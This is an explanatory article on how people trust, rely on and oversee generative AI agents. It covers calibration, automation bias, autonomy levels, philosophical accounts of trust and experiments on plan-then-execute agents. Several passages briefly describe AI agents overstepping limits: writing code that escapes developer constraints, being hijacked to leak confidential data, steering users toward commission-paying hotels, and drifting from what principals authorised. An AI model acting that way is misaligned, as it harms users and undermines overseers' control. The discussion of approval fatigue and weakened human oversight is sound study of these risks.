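# Trust in generative AI agents and human autonomy when people delegate to them

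## What trust, reliance and autonomy mean when an AI system acts for you

An AI agent is a system built on a generative model, usually a large language model, that plans and takes actions with software tools on a user's behalf. For example, an agent can search for fares, fill in the passenger details and pay for a flight, whereas a chatbot that recommends a flight leaves the purchase to the user. Researchers study how people come to trust such agents, whether that trust matches how well the agents work, and whether people who delegate tasks stay in charge of their own goals and decisions. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, and some of it suits agents less well than those systems.

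### One booking, many decisions

A user might ask an agent for a trip to Lisbon, 12 to 15 March, for under 900 euros. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave people a simulated agent for everyday tasks like this, including flight booking. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then used a tool to carry out each step. A user arranging the Lisbon trip this way can step in at several points.

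Before the agent does anything, the user decides what to hand over. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consultation, where a person collects suggestions and keeps the final decision, from delegation, where the system makes the decision. A user who asks for flight ideas is consulting the agent. If the user asks it to book the trip instead, they delegate many decisions that the request never mentions, such as how long a layover is tolerable.

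The agent then presents a plan, which the user can read, edit or approve with little scrutiny. If the agent's search finds 140 fares and it shows three, it has decided to drop the other 137, and few users will review that decision. Choosing between a 6 a.m. flight for 110 euros and a midday one for 170 is a judgement call, a decision with more than one defensible answer. At the payment step, the agent may show an approval prompt, a request that the user permit this one action, or it may run under auto-approve, a setting that lets it act without such prompts. The user can still check the confirmation afterwards, but by then a mistake may cost a cancellation fee.

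A user who checks only the payment controls how much money leaves the account and very little about what trip it buys.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trusted in the full sense, but the definition can be used without settling that question. It applies only when the person has something at stake, so a traveller who does not depend on the agent to make a booking has no need to trust it.

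Some earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to be vulnerable, and others the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See separate these meanings with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For the Lisbon trip, the belief might be that the agent found good fares last time. Trust is the attitude that grows from that belief, and the intention is to let the agent book again. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's output or letting it act.

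Any step in this sequence can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. People also rely on systems they distrust, which probably matters more with AI agents. A tired user can distrust the agent's hotel choice and accept it anyway because checking takes twenty minutes. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the other things that drive reliance. So researchers cannot infer how much people trusted an agent from a log of what they accepted, or predict what they will accept from a questionnaire about trust.

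Lee and See also ask what trust rests on, and name three bases:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its track record.
- Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it.

A traveller might trust the booking agent because the last four trips went well, because its search method makes sense, or because its developer takes no commission from hotels. According to Lee and See, trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, and trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. Most users of a language-model agent cannot inspect its process and know little about its purpose, so they are left to base their trust on its track record, which is often short.

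### Calibration, and a count that misses it

Writing about automation in general in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways its use goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they trace largely to false alarms that occur because designers ignored how rare the real event is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks and a detector fires wrongly on one check in a hundred, operators hear about ten false alarms for every true one, and they start to ignore the alarms. Abuse, for which the user is not to blame, is automating a function without regard for the effects on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

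Lee and See give an example of each kind of user failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For AI agents, the corresponding terms are overreliance, which means accepting an agent's work when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

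Calibrated trust is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See break this into parts. They use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes the user's trust. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions rather than the system as a whole, and temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability over time.

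An invented example shows why the parts matter. An agent makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Users A and B each accept 80 of the 100, and a third user accepts them all.

| | User A | User B | Accepts everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 78 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 2 | 16 | 0 |
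| Wrong suggestions rejected | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct decisions in total | 96 | 68 | 80 |

A and B both accept 80% of the agent's suggestions, which equals the agent's reliability. A accepts 97.5% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones. B accepts 80% of the right suggestions and 80% of the wrong ones, which is what rejecting one in five suggestions at random would produce on average. B may correctly believe that the agent is right four times in five, but has no sense of which suggestions are right.

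B also makes fewer correct decisions than the user who accepts everything, avoiding 4 bad acceptances but making 16 needless rejections. B's caution is therefore worthwhile only if a bad acceptance does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That might be true for a card payment, but it surely isn't for a restaurant suggestion.

Measuring calibration therefore requires knowing which suggestions were right, not just the acceptance rate. Even the full table shows reliance rather than trust, since A might have checked all 100 suggestions against the airline's site and trusted none of them.

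Counts of how often people check an AI's output have the same weakness. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up on the output by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when the request needed greater expertise. This suggests they were selective about which outputs they followed up on, but a follow-up rate does not show whether they selected the ones that were wrong.

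### Automation bias

Automation bias is a well-studied form of overreliance in which people tend to let an automated aid replace their own monitoring and checking. It produces two types of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources.

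*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a direct test in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response, and for six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

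Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, these people estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. Their stated beliefs therefore showed too little trust, yet they relied on the aid too much during the twelve faulty events. This shows why trust and reliance need to be measured separately.

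The aid still helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A user of an AI agent may likewise do better on average but be worse at catching failures that the agent does not report. Inexperience does not seem to explain the effect, although the participants were students with no flying career at stake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency, a related lapse in monitoring, affects experts as well as novices, arises when other tasks compete for attention, and does not go away with simple practice.

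### Two kinds of autonomy

Human autonomy is a person's ability to set their own goals and make decisions for reasons they would endorse. Agent autonomy is how far an agent acts without human approval or correction. More of one does not necessarily mean less of the other, though the shared word makes that easy to assume.

Engineers have graded machine autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea vehicles, and through it to the levels now familiar from driverless cars. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the role left to the user. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they look like this:

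| Level | User's role | The booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every search and click |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and book together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks about preferences, such as early or midday flights |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only at risky moments, such as payment, or when it gets stuck |
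| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything; the user has an activity log and an emergency off switch |

The labels can be confusing because an older scale by Morris and colleagues uses some of the same words for the AI's role. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the "consultant" in that scale as the AI.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable it is and how many tools it can use. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy, while one with broad tool access that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy. Yet according to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs, not how much involvement it requires from the user.

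None of these levels measures the user's own autonomy. One user might think about the trip, set a budget, rule out flights before eight and insist on a hotel within walking distance, then let the agent book without asking again. The agent has high autonomy, but the user has given up little that they care about. Another user might click "yes" eleven times on options they had no part in shaping. That agent is rated low on autonomy, but its user has little control either. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent user disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver level. Parasuraman and Riley's notion of abuse also applies here, since a designer can leave the user with a confirm button and no real decision.

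### What generative AI changed

The old definitions carry over to AI agents, but people now have a harder time matching their trust to an agent's reliability.

One reason is that generative models write fluent, sensible prose even when they are wrong. Earlier machines could also fail silently, as the Royal Majesty did, but they didn't produce plausible prose when they failed. OpenAI, describing scientific work with its earlier model GPT-5, warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs. Users can't reliably judge a travel plan by how competent it sounds, because bad plans can sound as competent as good ones. In their own study, He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled participants.

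Tasks have also become more open-ended. Skitka's participants had instruments that were always right, and each of the 100 events had a correct response. The Lisbon trip has no such gauge. Some parts of it can be right or wrong, such as whether the flight lands before the conference starts, but much of it is judgement calls, where overreliance and underreliance have no meaning because no answer is wrong. A table like the one for users A and B cannot cover these decisions, which bear most directly on human autonomy.

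Agents also often carry out tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a twenty-step task comes out right about 36% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. Still, a user who watches a few steps go well can become far too confident about the whole task. An early error can also affect later steps. If an agent gets the arrival date wrong at step two, it can make the hotel booking at step nine without any further mistake and still book the wrong night.

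The last difficulty is that reliability varies sharply between tasks that look alike. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without human intervention. From 1 August to 18 October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A researcher who expected the midpoint, 52%, on both tasks would underestimate the agents by 27 points on monitoring and overestimate them by 27 points on the code. To avoid these errors, the researcher would have to judge each task separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity. People find this difficult. Biswas and colleagues found that users carry part of their estimate of an AI system's accuracy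 from one task into the next.

Trust can also become outdated. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise could reflect better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Either way, a researcher who judged the agents fairly in March and didn't update that judgment would have underrated them by autumn, at least on the kind of work colleagues were then delegating.

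## Philosophical and formal accounts of delegating to a machine

Lee and See's definition leaves open whether a machine is the kind of thing people can trust. Philosophers disagree about this, and their answers affect whom a user may blame when an agent books the wrong hotel. They also disagree about whether delegating gives people more or less control over their lives.

### Trust or mere reliance

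*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. It compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting another party means predicting, usually from its track record, that it will do the job. The affective account adds that the trusted party acts out of goodwill and responds to being counted on. On the normative account, the trusted party has a commitment to the other person and must answer for breaking it. All three require confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, and vulnerability to its actions. AI systems can meet those conditions, but they feel no goodwill and cannot bear moral responsibility. Only the rational account fits them, and Ryan thinks that account describes reliance rather than trust.

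Ryan borrows the philosopher Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour without finding him trustworthy. If he lapses, he disappoints them, but he can't betray them because they never trusted him. Ryan thinks a faulty AI system can likewise disappoint its users but not betray them.

This dispute is partly about words. Ryan uses "reliance" to mean a prediction that something will perform, which is closer to what Lee and See call trust than to what they call reliance. But Ryan also has a practical worry that if people treat an automated car as the party they trusted, its manufacturer can disown the fault for a crash by pointing to the car's independence. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, in 2019 called the idea of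 trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the opposite view against four commentators. On their account, as *Beyond the algorithm* summarises it, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and goodwill is not required. A machine's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of performing well. A machine could therefore be trustworthy in this sense. But an agent that a travel company designed to favour hotels paying commission would seem to fulfil its design function while working against the traveller.

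Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that doesn't depend on motives. Someone who trusts a thing in this way doesn't question that it will do its job. They are disposed to accept this immediately, and also to turn away doubts about accepting it. Only strong evidence can make them reconsider.

Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall may know that modern ropes almost never break and still worry about this one. The beginner relies on the rope without trusting it. Experienced climbers can concentrate on the climb because they don't think about the rope. Nguyen also describes being hit head-on by another car. Afterwards, Nguyen depended on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could no longer put them out of mind.

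Nguyen's account also offers an answer to the point about betrayal. Nguyen argues that people feel betrayed by a failing memory because they had built it into how they think and act, and that they can build a phone or a rope into their activities in the same way. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust alongside trust in people, so Ryan could be right about trust in people and Nguyen about this other form.

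On Nguyen's account, trusting an agent is different from believing it is reliable. Two users may both believe that an agent gets 97% of its actions right. If one reads every action and the other turns on auto-approve and stops thinking about it, only the second trusts the agent in Nguyen's sense. Nguyen describes how climbers acquire this attitude by repeatedly jumping off a little above their last anchor until falling bores them. That makes sense with a sound rope, because the hundredth practice fall is much like the first. A user who approves a hundred harmless file edits gets similar practice, but the agent's next action may be of a different kind, such as a payment.

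### When trust is justified

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, ask when a user has good reason to trust. They argue that competence is not enough, because an able assistant may serve someone else's interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the two things at stake competence trust, which concerns skills, and alignment trust, which concerns motives. Both can apply to the assistant and to the company behind it, so a traveller using the Lisbon booking agent has four things to find out:

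| | Competence | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Can it find and book a suitable flight? | Does it pursue the trip the user wants, or only the lowest fare? |
| The developer | Does the company test the agent and repair faults? | Does the company earn more if the user picks a certain hotel? |

Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems lack the motives and commitments of a moral agent, but they think it can still make sense to talk of trust. One reason they give is that people may trust a system by trusting those who built or verified it. Ryan also accepts that people can trust developers, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Another reason is that philosophers use "reliance" to imply regular and predictable behaviour, which AI systems often don't show, while trust involves uncertainty and so can apply to them. This second argument seems weaker, because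 a gambler is uncertain about how dice will land but doesn't trust them.

The more useful part of Manzini and colleagues' account concerns alignment. If an agent makes four good travel bookings, that is some evidence that it is competent. It is much weaker evidence that the agent isn't steering the user, because a traveller who sees three hotels can't tell what the agent left out. Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance. Few users could gather all that themselves, so most would have to depend on rules and inspections, as patients do when they enter a hospital without knowing the staff.

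### The case that delegation extends autonomy

Delegating decisions that people don't care about can give them more control over the ones they do care about, because it leaves them more time to deliberate. In 2018, the philosopher John Danaher found some legitimate concerns about outsourcing tasks to AI assistants, but no decisive objection.

Nguyen grounds the argument in the way people save effort by trusting their own past decisions. Someone who decided in the morning to cook a stir-fry buys the ingredients in the evening without reconsidering. Trust in outside things works similarly. Nguyen and Nguyen's spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking who added each item or why. Each lets the other's decisions direct their actions without losing control of what the household eats.

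*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent that helps a blind user navigate busy staircases. The user decides where to go, and the agent makes more places practical to reach.

The argument assumes that people spend the attention they save on things they value. If an agent interrupts its user every few minutes for permission, the user may spend that attention supervising it instead.

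### The case that delegation erodes autonomy

The philosopher Carina Prunkl distinguishes two parts of human autonomy, and delegation could damage either one. Authenticity means that a person's values and reasons are their own and not the product of manipulation. Agency, in Prunkl's sense, means that the person can act on those values and reasons.

Nguyen also gives the best example for authenticity, a fitness tracker whose daily scores and rankings invite the wearer to exercise for different reasons. Someone who took up walking to feel better may end up walking for the step count. Nguyen adds that when people build a complex service such as Google Search into their thinking, they let its operator change part of how they think, often without their noticing. Similarly, if a developer changes how a booking agent ranks hotels, its users will take different trips without having decided to. Nguyen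 considers it an error, and a modern form of gullibility, to accept such tools too readily, but doesn't conclude that people should refuse them.

Agency raises the question of whether people can take control back. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sets five conditions for delegation that is compatible with it:

- The user authorises the delegation and can revoke it.
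- The agent's authority has clear limits, such as a spending cap.
- The user can reconstruct what the agent did and why.
- The user can interrupt, refuse or revise what it does.
- The user keeps the practical ability to supervise and judge.

A developer can build much of Mateescu's first four conditions into an agent's settings. Limits are harder to maintain when one agent hands work to another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "agency loss" for an agent's departure from what its principal authorised or expected, and notes that longer chains of delegation leave more room for it. The last condition depends on the user, who may have the right to cancel an agent's authority but no longer know when to do so, or how to do the work without the agent.

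In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising current agents makes people worse at supervising them, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them. After many requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell et al. call approval fatigue. They also lose track of the state of the task and get less practice at the skills needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a system can do, the less ready its operator is to step in when it fails.

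Developers may train agents on users' approvals, which could create a feedback loop. A tired user tends to approve a plan that reads smoothly, so training could favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that encourage scrutiny. This could happen whenever users approve plans without checking them carefully, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

The evidence does not fully support the slogan. Some of the studies cited for it concern people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised an agent. These studies can suggest that using AI weakens a person's ability to oversee an agent later, but not that overseeing one does. How much skill people lose has to be measured.

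The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that judging a returned document is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. That makes adaptation harder, though it doesn't show that people won't manage it. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper replies that a tired user may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can't produce those advances if the users are no longer paying attention.

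### Testing each case against the other's example

The staircase is a hard case for those who think delegation erodes autonomy. The user has the same reasons for making the journey with or without the agent, so delegating does not threaten authenticity. Control is a more serious concern, since a person who stops practising with a cane could be stranded if the agent fails halfway down. That risk is a good reason to keep a fallback, but it hardly shows that the person was freer when they avoided the stairs. Mateescu accepts this and says that delegation is often necessary.

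The fitness tracker is an equally serious problem for the case for delegation, which treats a person's values as settled and the tool as a way to serve them. Here the tool changes the values. Asking wearers whether they are satisfied won't resolve this, because they may now judge by the step count. A defender could reply that people also pick up goals from coaches and friends, and later endorse them. That reply is fair when the person can notice the influence and reject it, but much less convincing when a company can change the influence without the person seeing.

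A programmer who approves an agent's code without understanding it is in a similar position. If they care about designing products and not at all about writing functions, the agent has freed them to do what they value. But they still have to decide whether to release the code, and if they can't tell good code from bad, they can't make that decision for reasons of their own.

So it matters which parts of a task a person keeps. The user on the stairs still chooses the destination and can tell whether they have arrived. The walker may lose control of the goal, and the programmer loses the ability to judge the result. A user who keeps control of the goal and can judge the result can let an agent act very independently and still be in charge. In many tasks, however, setting the goal is hard to separate from carrying it out. A traveller who asks for "a good hotel near the conference" has set a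 goal, but the agent decides much of what "good" means.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels using the same model, tools and request at each level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The levels differ in who plans the research and what the user can do about it.

| User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
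| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user | Direct the work and call on the agent for search terms, summaries or code |
| Collaborator | User and agent | Edit the plan, keep some tasks, take over the agent's work |
| Consultant | The agent | Give preferences, ask for changes, pause the work |
| Approver | The agent | Supply a password, accept or reject a proposed action |
| Observer | The agent | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

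A collaborator who sees the agent inventing references can finish the job themselves. A consultant may have to ask the agent to fix the problem instead. The step from consultant to approver is less visible. An agent might ask a consultant what the final report should contain. At the approver level, it chooses a casual bulleted document and asks the user to confirm, offering alternatives if the user says no. Approvers therefore still make decisions, but among options the agent has framed.

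Feng and colleagues don't treat a higher level as better. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the collaborator role where people gain something from doing part of the task themselves, such as practising a language. The approver role suits work with many small decisions, where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of the observer role may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except possibly when the agent works in a closed environment where its errors can't affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

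Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues suggest that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their general capabilities progress. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running the agent alone, then adding approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes a set threshold. The least help it needs determines its level. But a more capable agent will usually need less help, so the test doesn't cleanly separate autonomy as a design choice from capability.

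The levels also leave out how hard each role is, a criticism Mitchell and colleagues make of formal accounts of the user's role in general. Moving up a level can leave the user with fewer decisions but make each one harder. An approver has fewer interactions than a collaborator, but must judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of a plan someone else wrote and steps they didn't watch.

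### The argument against full autonomy

The 2025 position paper led by Mitchell uses another scale, based on what the model controls in a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the output determines which branch the program follows, which tools it uses and with what inputs, and which steps it takes and when it stops. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the constraints its developers set.

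Mitchell and colleagues examine how fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, are affected as people give up control to an agent. They find that some benefits grow, particularly assistance and efficiency, but so do the risks, and they think the risks to safety matter most. Steps that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. An agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and an outsider who hijacks an agent can use it to extract confidential information. At lower levels of autonomy, developers limit what code the agent can run, but an agent that writes its own code can get around those limits in ways nobody foresaw. They see no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms in letting agents write their own code, so they conclude that developers should stop short of it.

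They support the conclusion with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. It is a good example of human control, but a demanding one, because those people had independent evidence to consult, which a user who reads only the agent's own account of its work does not have.

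The authors discuss the view that fully autonomous systems could offset human error or help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that even very general AI should remain under some human control. Feng and colleagues' two exceptions are a narrower reply. The general link between autonomy and risk isn't decisive if an agent runs in a sealed simulation or if human involvement demonstrably makes the outcome worse.

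The argument also depends heavily on the definition. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which would put them at the top of the 2025 scale. But if a developer confines such an agent to a sandbox and the user approves each command, the agent is not operating beyond its constraints, and Feng and colleagues would call its user an approver. The argument is much stronger against agents that can escape human limits than against agents that merely write code.

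The 2026 paper raises a further difficulty for the 2025 argument, which favours semi-autonomous agents because people keep some control over them. If people supervise agents less carefully as they use them more, some of that control is only nominal. The two positions are consistent, since the later paper asks developers and employers to support overseers better. But the 2025 argument has to compare a fully autonomous agent with one that has a realistic overseer, who may be tired.

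### A rule for deciding when to check

Users can't check everything, so they need some way to choose. The following rule is an illustration constructed for this purpose, not a finding from any of these papers. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the agent's action is right.
- d is the chance that a check catches the error if the action is wrong.
- L is the loss from an error that gets through.
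- c is the cost of checking, including the user's time.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1−p)·L. With one, the user pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of c + (1−p)·(1−d)·L. The second amount is smaller than the first when

(1−p)·d·L > c

Suppose the agent is right 97% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and each check costs £0.50. Checking an action that could lose £20 saves 0.03 × 0.5 × £20 = £0.30 on average, which is less than the check costs. Checking one that could lose £2,000 saves £30 on average. Checking is worthwhile when the possible loss is more than about £33.

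The rule assumes that a check never rejects a correct action. If the user wrongly blocks 2% of correct actions and each wrongful block costs £5, a check costs about 10p more on average and the break-even loss rises to about £40.

A bigger problem is that users don't know p, which differs from task to task. With the other numbers unchanged, checking is worthwhile above £100 if the agent is right 99% of the time, but above £5 if it is right only 80% of the time. A user who applies an estimate from a familiar task to an unfamiliar one could set the threshold twenty times too high.

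The value of d also doesn't stay fixed. If approval fatigue sets in, each check catches fewer errors, partly because the user has made so many checks. Imagine 100 actions, of which 95 could lose £20 each and five could lose £2,000 each. Checking them all costs £50. If fatigue reduces d to 0.1, the checks save only £35.70 on average, so the user would do better not to check at all. Checking only the five large ones, with d still at 0.5, costs £2.50 and saves £150 on average. This invented example shows how requests for permission on trivial actions can make important ones less safe. Records of real use can show how often people approve actions, but a high approval rate alone isn't enough to determine d.

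Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that would change these quantities. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, to estimate d directly. Breaks and rotation between tasks might stop d from falling. Automated checks could cover properties that need no judgement, and reviewing related actions as a batch could lower c. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation.

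The rule also values a check only for the losses it avoids. People may also value making a decision or taking part in an activity, as participants did in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). Adding a term v for that value changes the condition to (1−p)·d·L + v > c. For a judgement call, such as whether to take the early flight or the midday one, p has no clear meaning and v may be the only reason to get involved. The term v also includes the value of practice. A programmer who reviews a low-risk change by hand may lose money on that review but become better able to judge the next high-risk change.

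## Experiments on whether people trust agents at the right moments

Someone deciding whether to check an agent's work needs a rough estimate of how likely the work is to be right. In everyday use, it is hard to tell whether that estimate is accurate, because people often never learn which of the agent's steps were wrong. In experiments, researchers know which plans are flawed and which answers are false, so they can see whether people's trust drops in those cases.

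### Plans that look right

The most direct test with an agent that both plans and acts comes from He and colleagues, whose simulated booking agent appeared earlier. They analysed results from 248 participants recruited online, who each did six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a week in Japan. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

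The agent's first plan was sound for the alarms, the flights and the Japan trip, and flawed for the other three tasks. The researchers let about half the participants edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. About half of each group could also step in during execution, when the agent showed them each action before taking it and they could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action by hand. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, one of which could only watch.

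Participants then said, yes or no, whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer scored 1 if it was "yes" for a plan the researchers had given their top rating of 5 or "no" for a plan they had rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored trust in the finished execution the same way, based on whether the result was correct. They called these scores calibrated trust. A group's average is the share of its members whose answer matched the plan's rating or the result's correctness.

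Calibrated trust in the plan was between 0.03 and 0.27 on the three tasks with flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and between 0.75 and 0.97 on the three with sound plans. A simpler explanation than skill at recognising good plans is that people tended to trust plans whether or not they were sound. Someone who trusts every plan scores 1 on each sound plan and 0 on each flawed one, for an average of 0.50, which was also the average across all participants.

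Converting the scores back into answers makes this clearer. The table covers the 63 people who only watched.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Agent's result was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
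| Japan trip | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the agent's plans, and the agent got 54% of the tasks right. Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution, meaning that it barely changed with the agent's ability.

The table also shows a weakness in the scoring. People who trusted the credit card plan were marked as mistaken, even though the agent usually completed that task correctly. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgement, but the agent then picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request and nearly always failed. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because 89% of people trusted a plan that never worked.

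Even there, the flaw was hard to see. The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, but the second step of this plan contained two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, so the agent bought the euros and didn't sell the dollars. To prevent this, a participant had to remember the one-action rule from the tutorial and split the step. Knowing about money didn't help. Real agents also have hidden rules, usually with no tutorial to explain them, so the result is still relevant. But it is weaker evidence of how people would handle a plan with an obvious mistake, such as a wrong date.

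People judged the agent better from its result than from its plan. Among those who only watched it do the currency task, 11% had distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the result. About half still trusted the result, even though one of the two transactions was missing.

### What stepping in achieved

He and colleagues expected that people who edited plans or supervised actions would become more critical and judge the agent more accurately, but they found no such improvement. Calibrated trust in the plan averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, and calibrated trust in the execution averaged 0.64 to 0.66. The only significant difference was on the alarm task, where people who could edit the plan judged it less accurately than people who couldn't. Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, since 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could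 step in during execution did so at least once.

Stepping in improved the results only when the agent had made a mistake. On the Japan trip, involvement in execution raised accuracy from 0.06 to 0.23, because some participants noticed that the agent had chosen the wrong itinerary. On the currency task, editing the plan raised accuracy from zero to 0.10. On the alarm task, the agent's plan was already correct, and editing it lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 because some participants' changes broke it.

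The Japan result is less encouraging than the near-quadrupling suggests. The agent showed these participants each action and waited for their approval, but most missed this chance to catch errors, and 77% of the trips still came out wrong.

Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy was 0.54 for people who only watched and 0.56 for people involved at both stages, so the extra work improved accuracy very little. People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution affected how much effort people reported and how well they thought they had done. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten minutes beyond the planned thirty. Involvement also made people less confident, which might have been useful in a group that trusted nearly everything, but it didn't make them better at telling good work from bad.

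People who had used automated assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's execution was correct (correlation −0.20), as were people more inclined to trust automation in general (−0.17). Both correlations are weak, but they give no reason to expect that familiarity alone will improve people's judgment.

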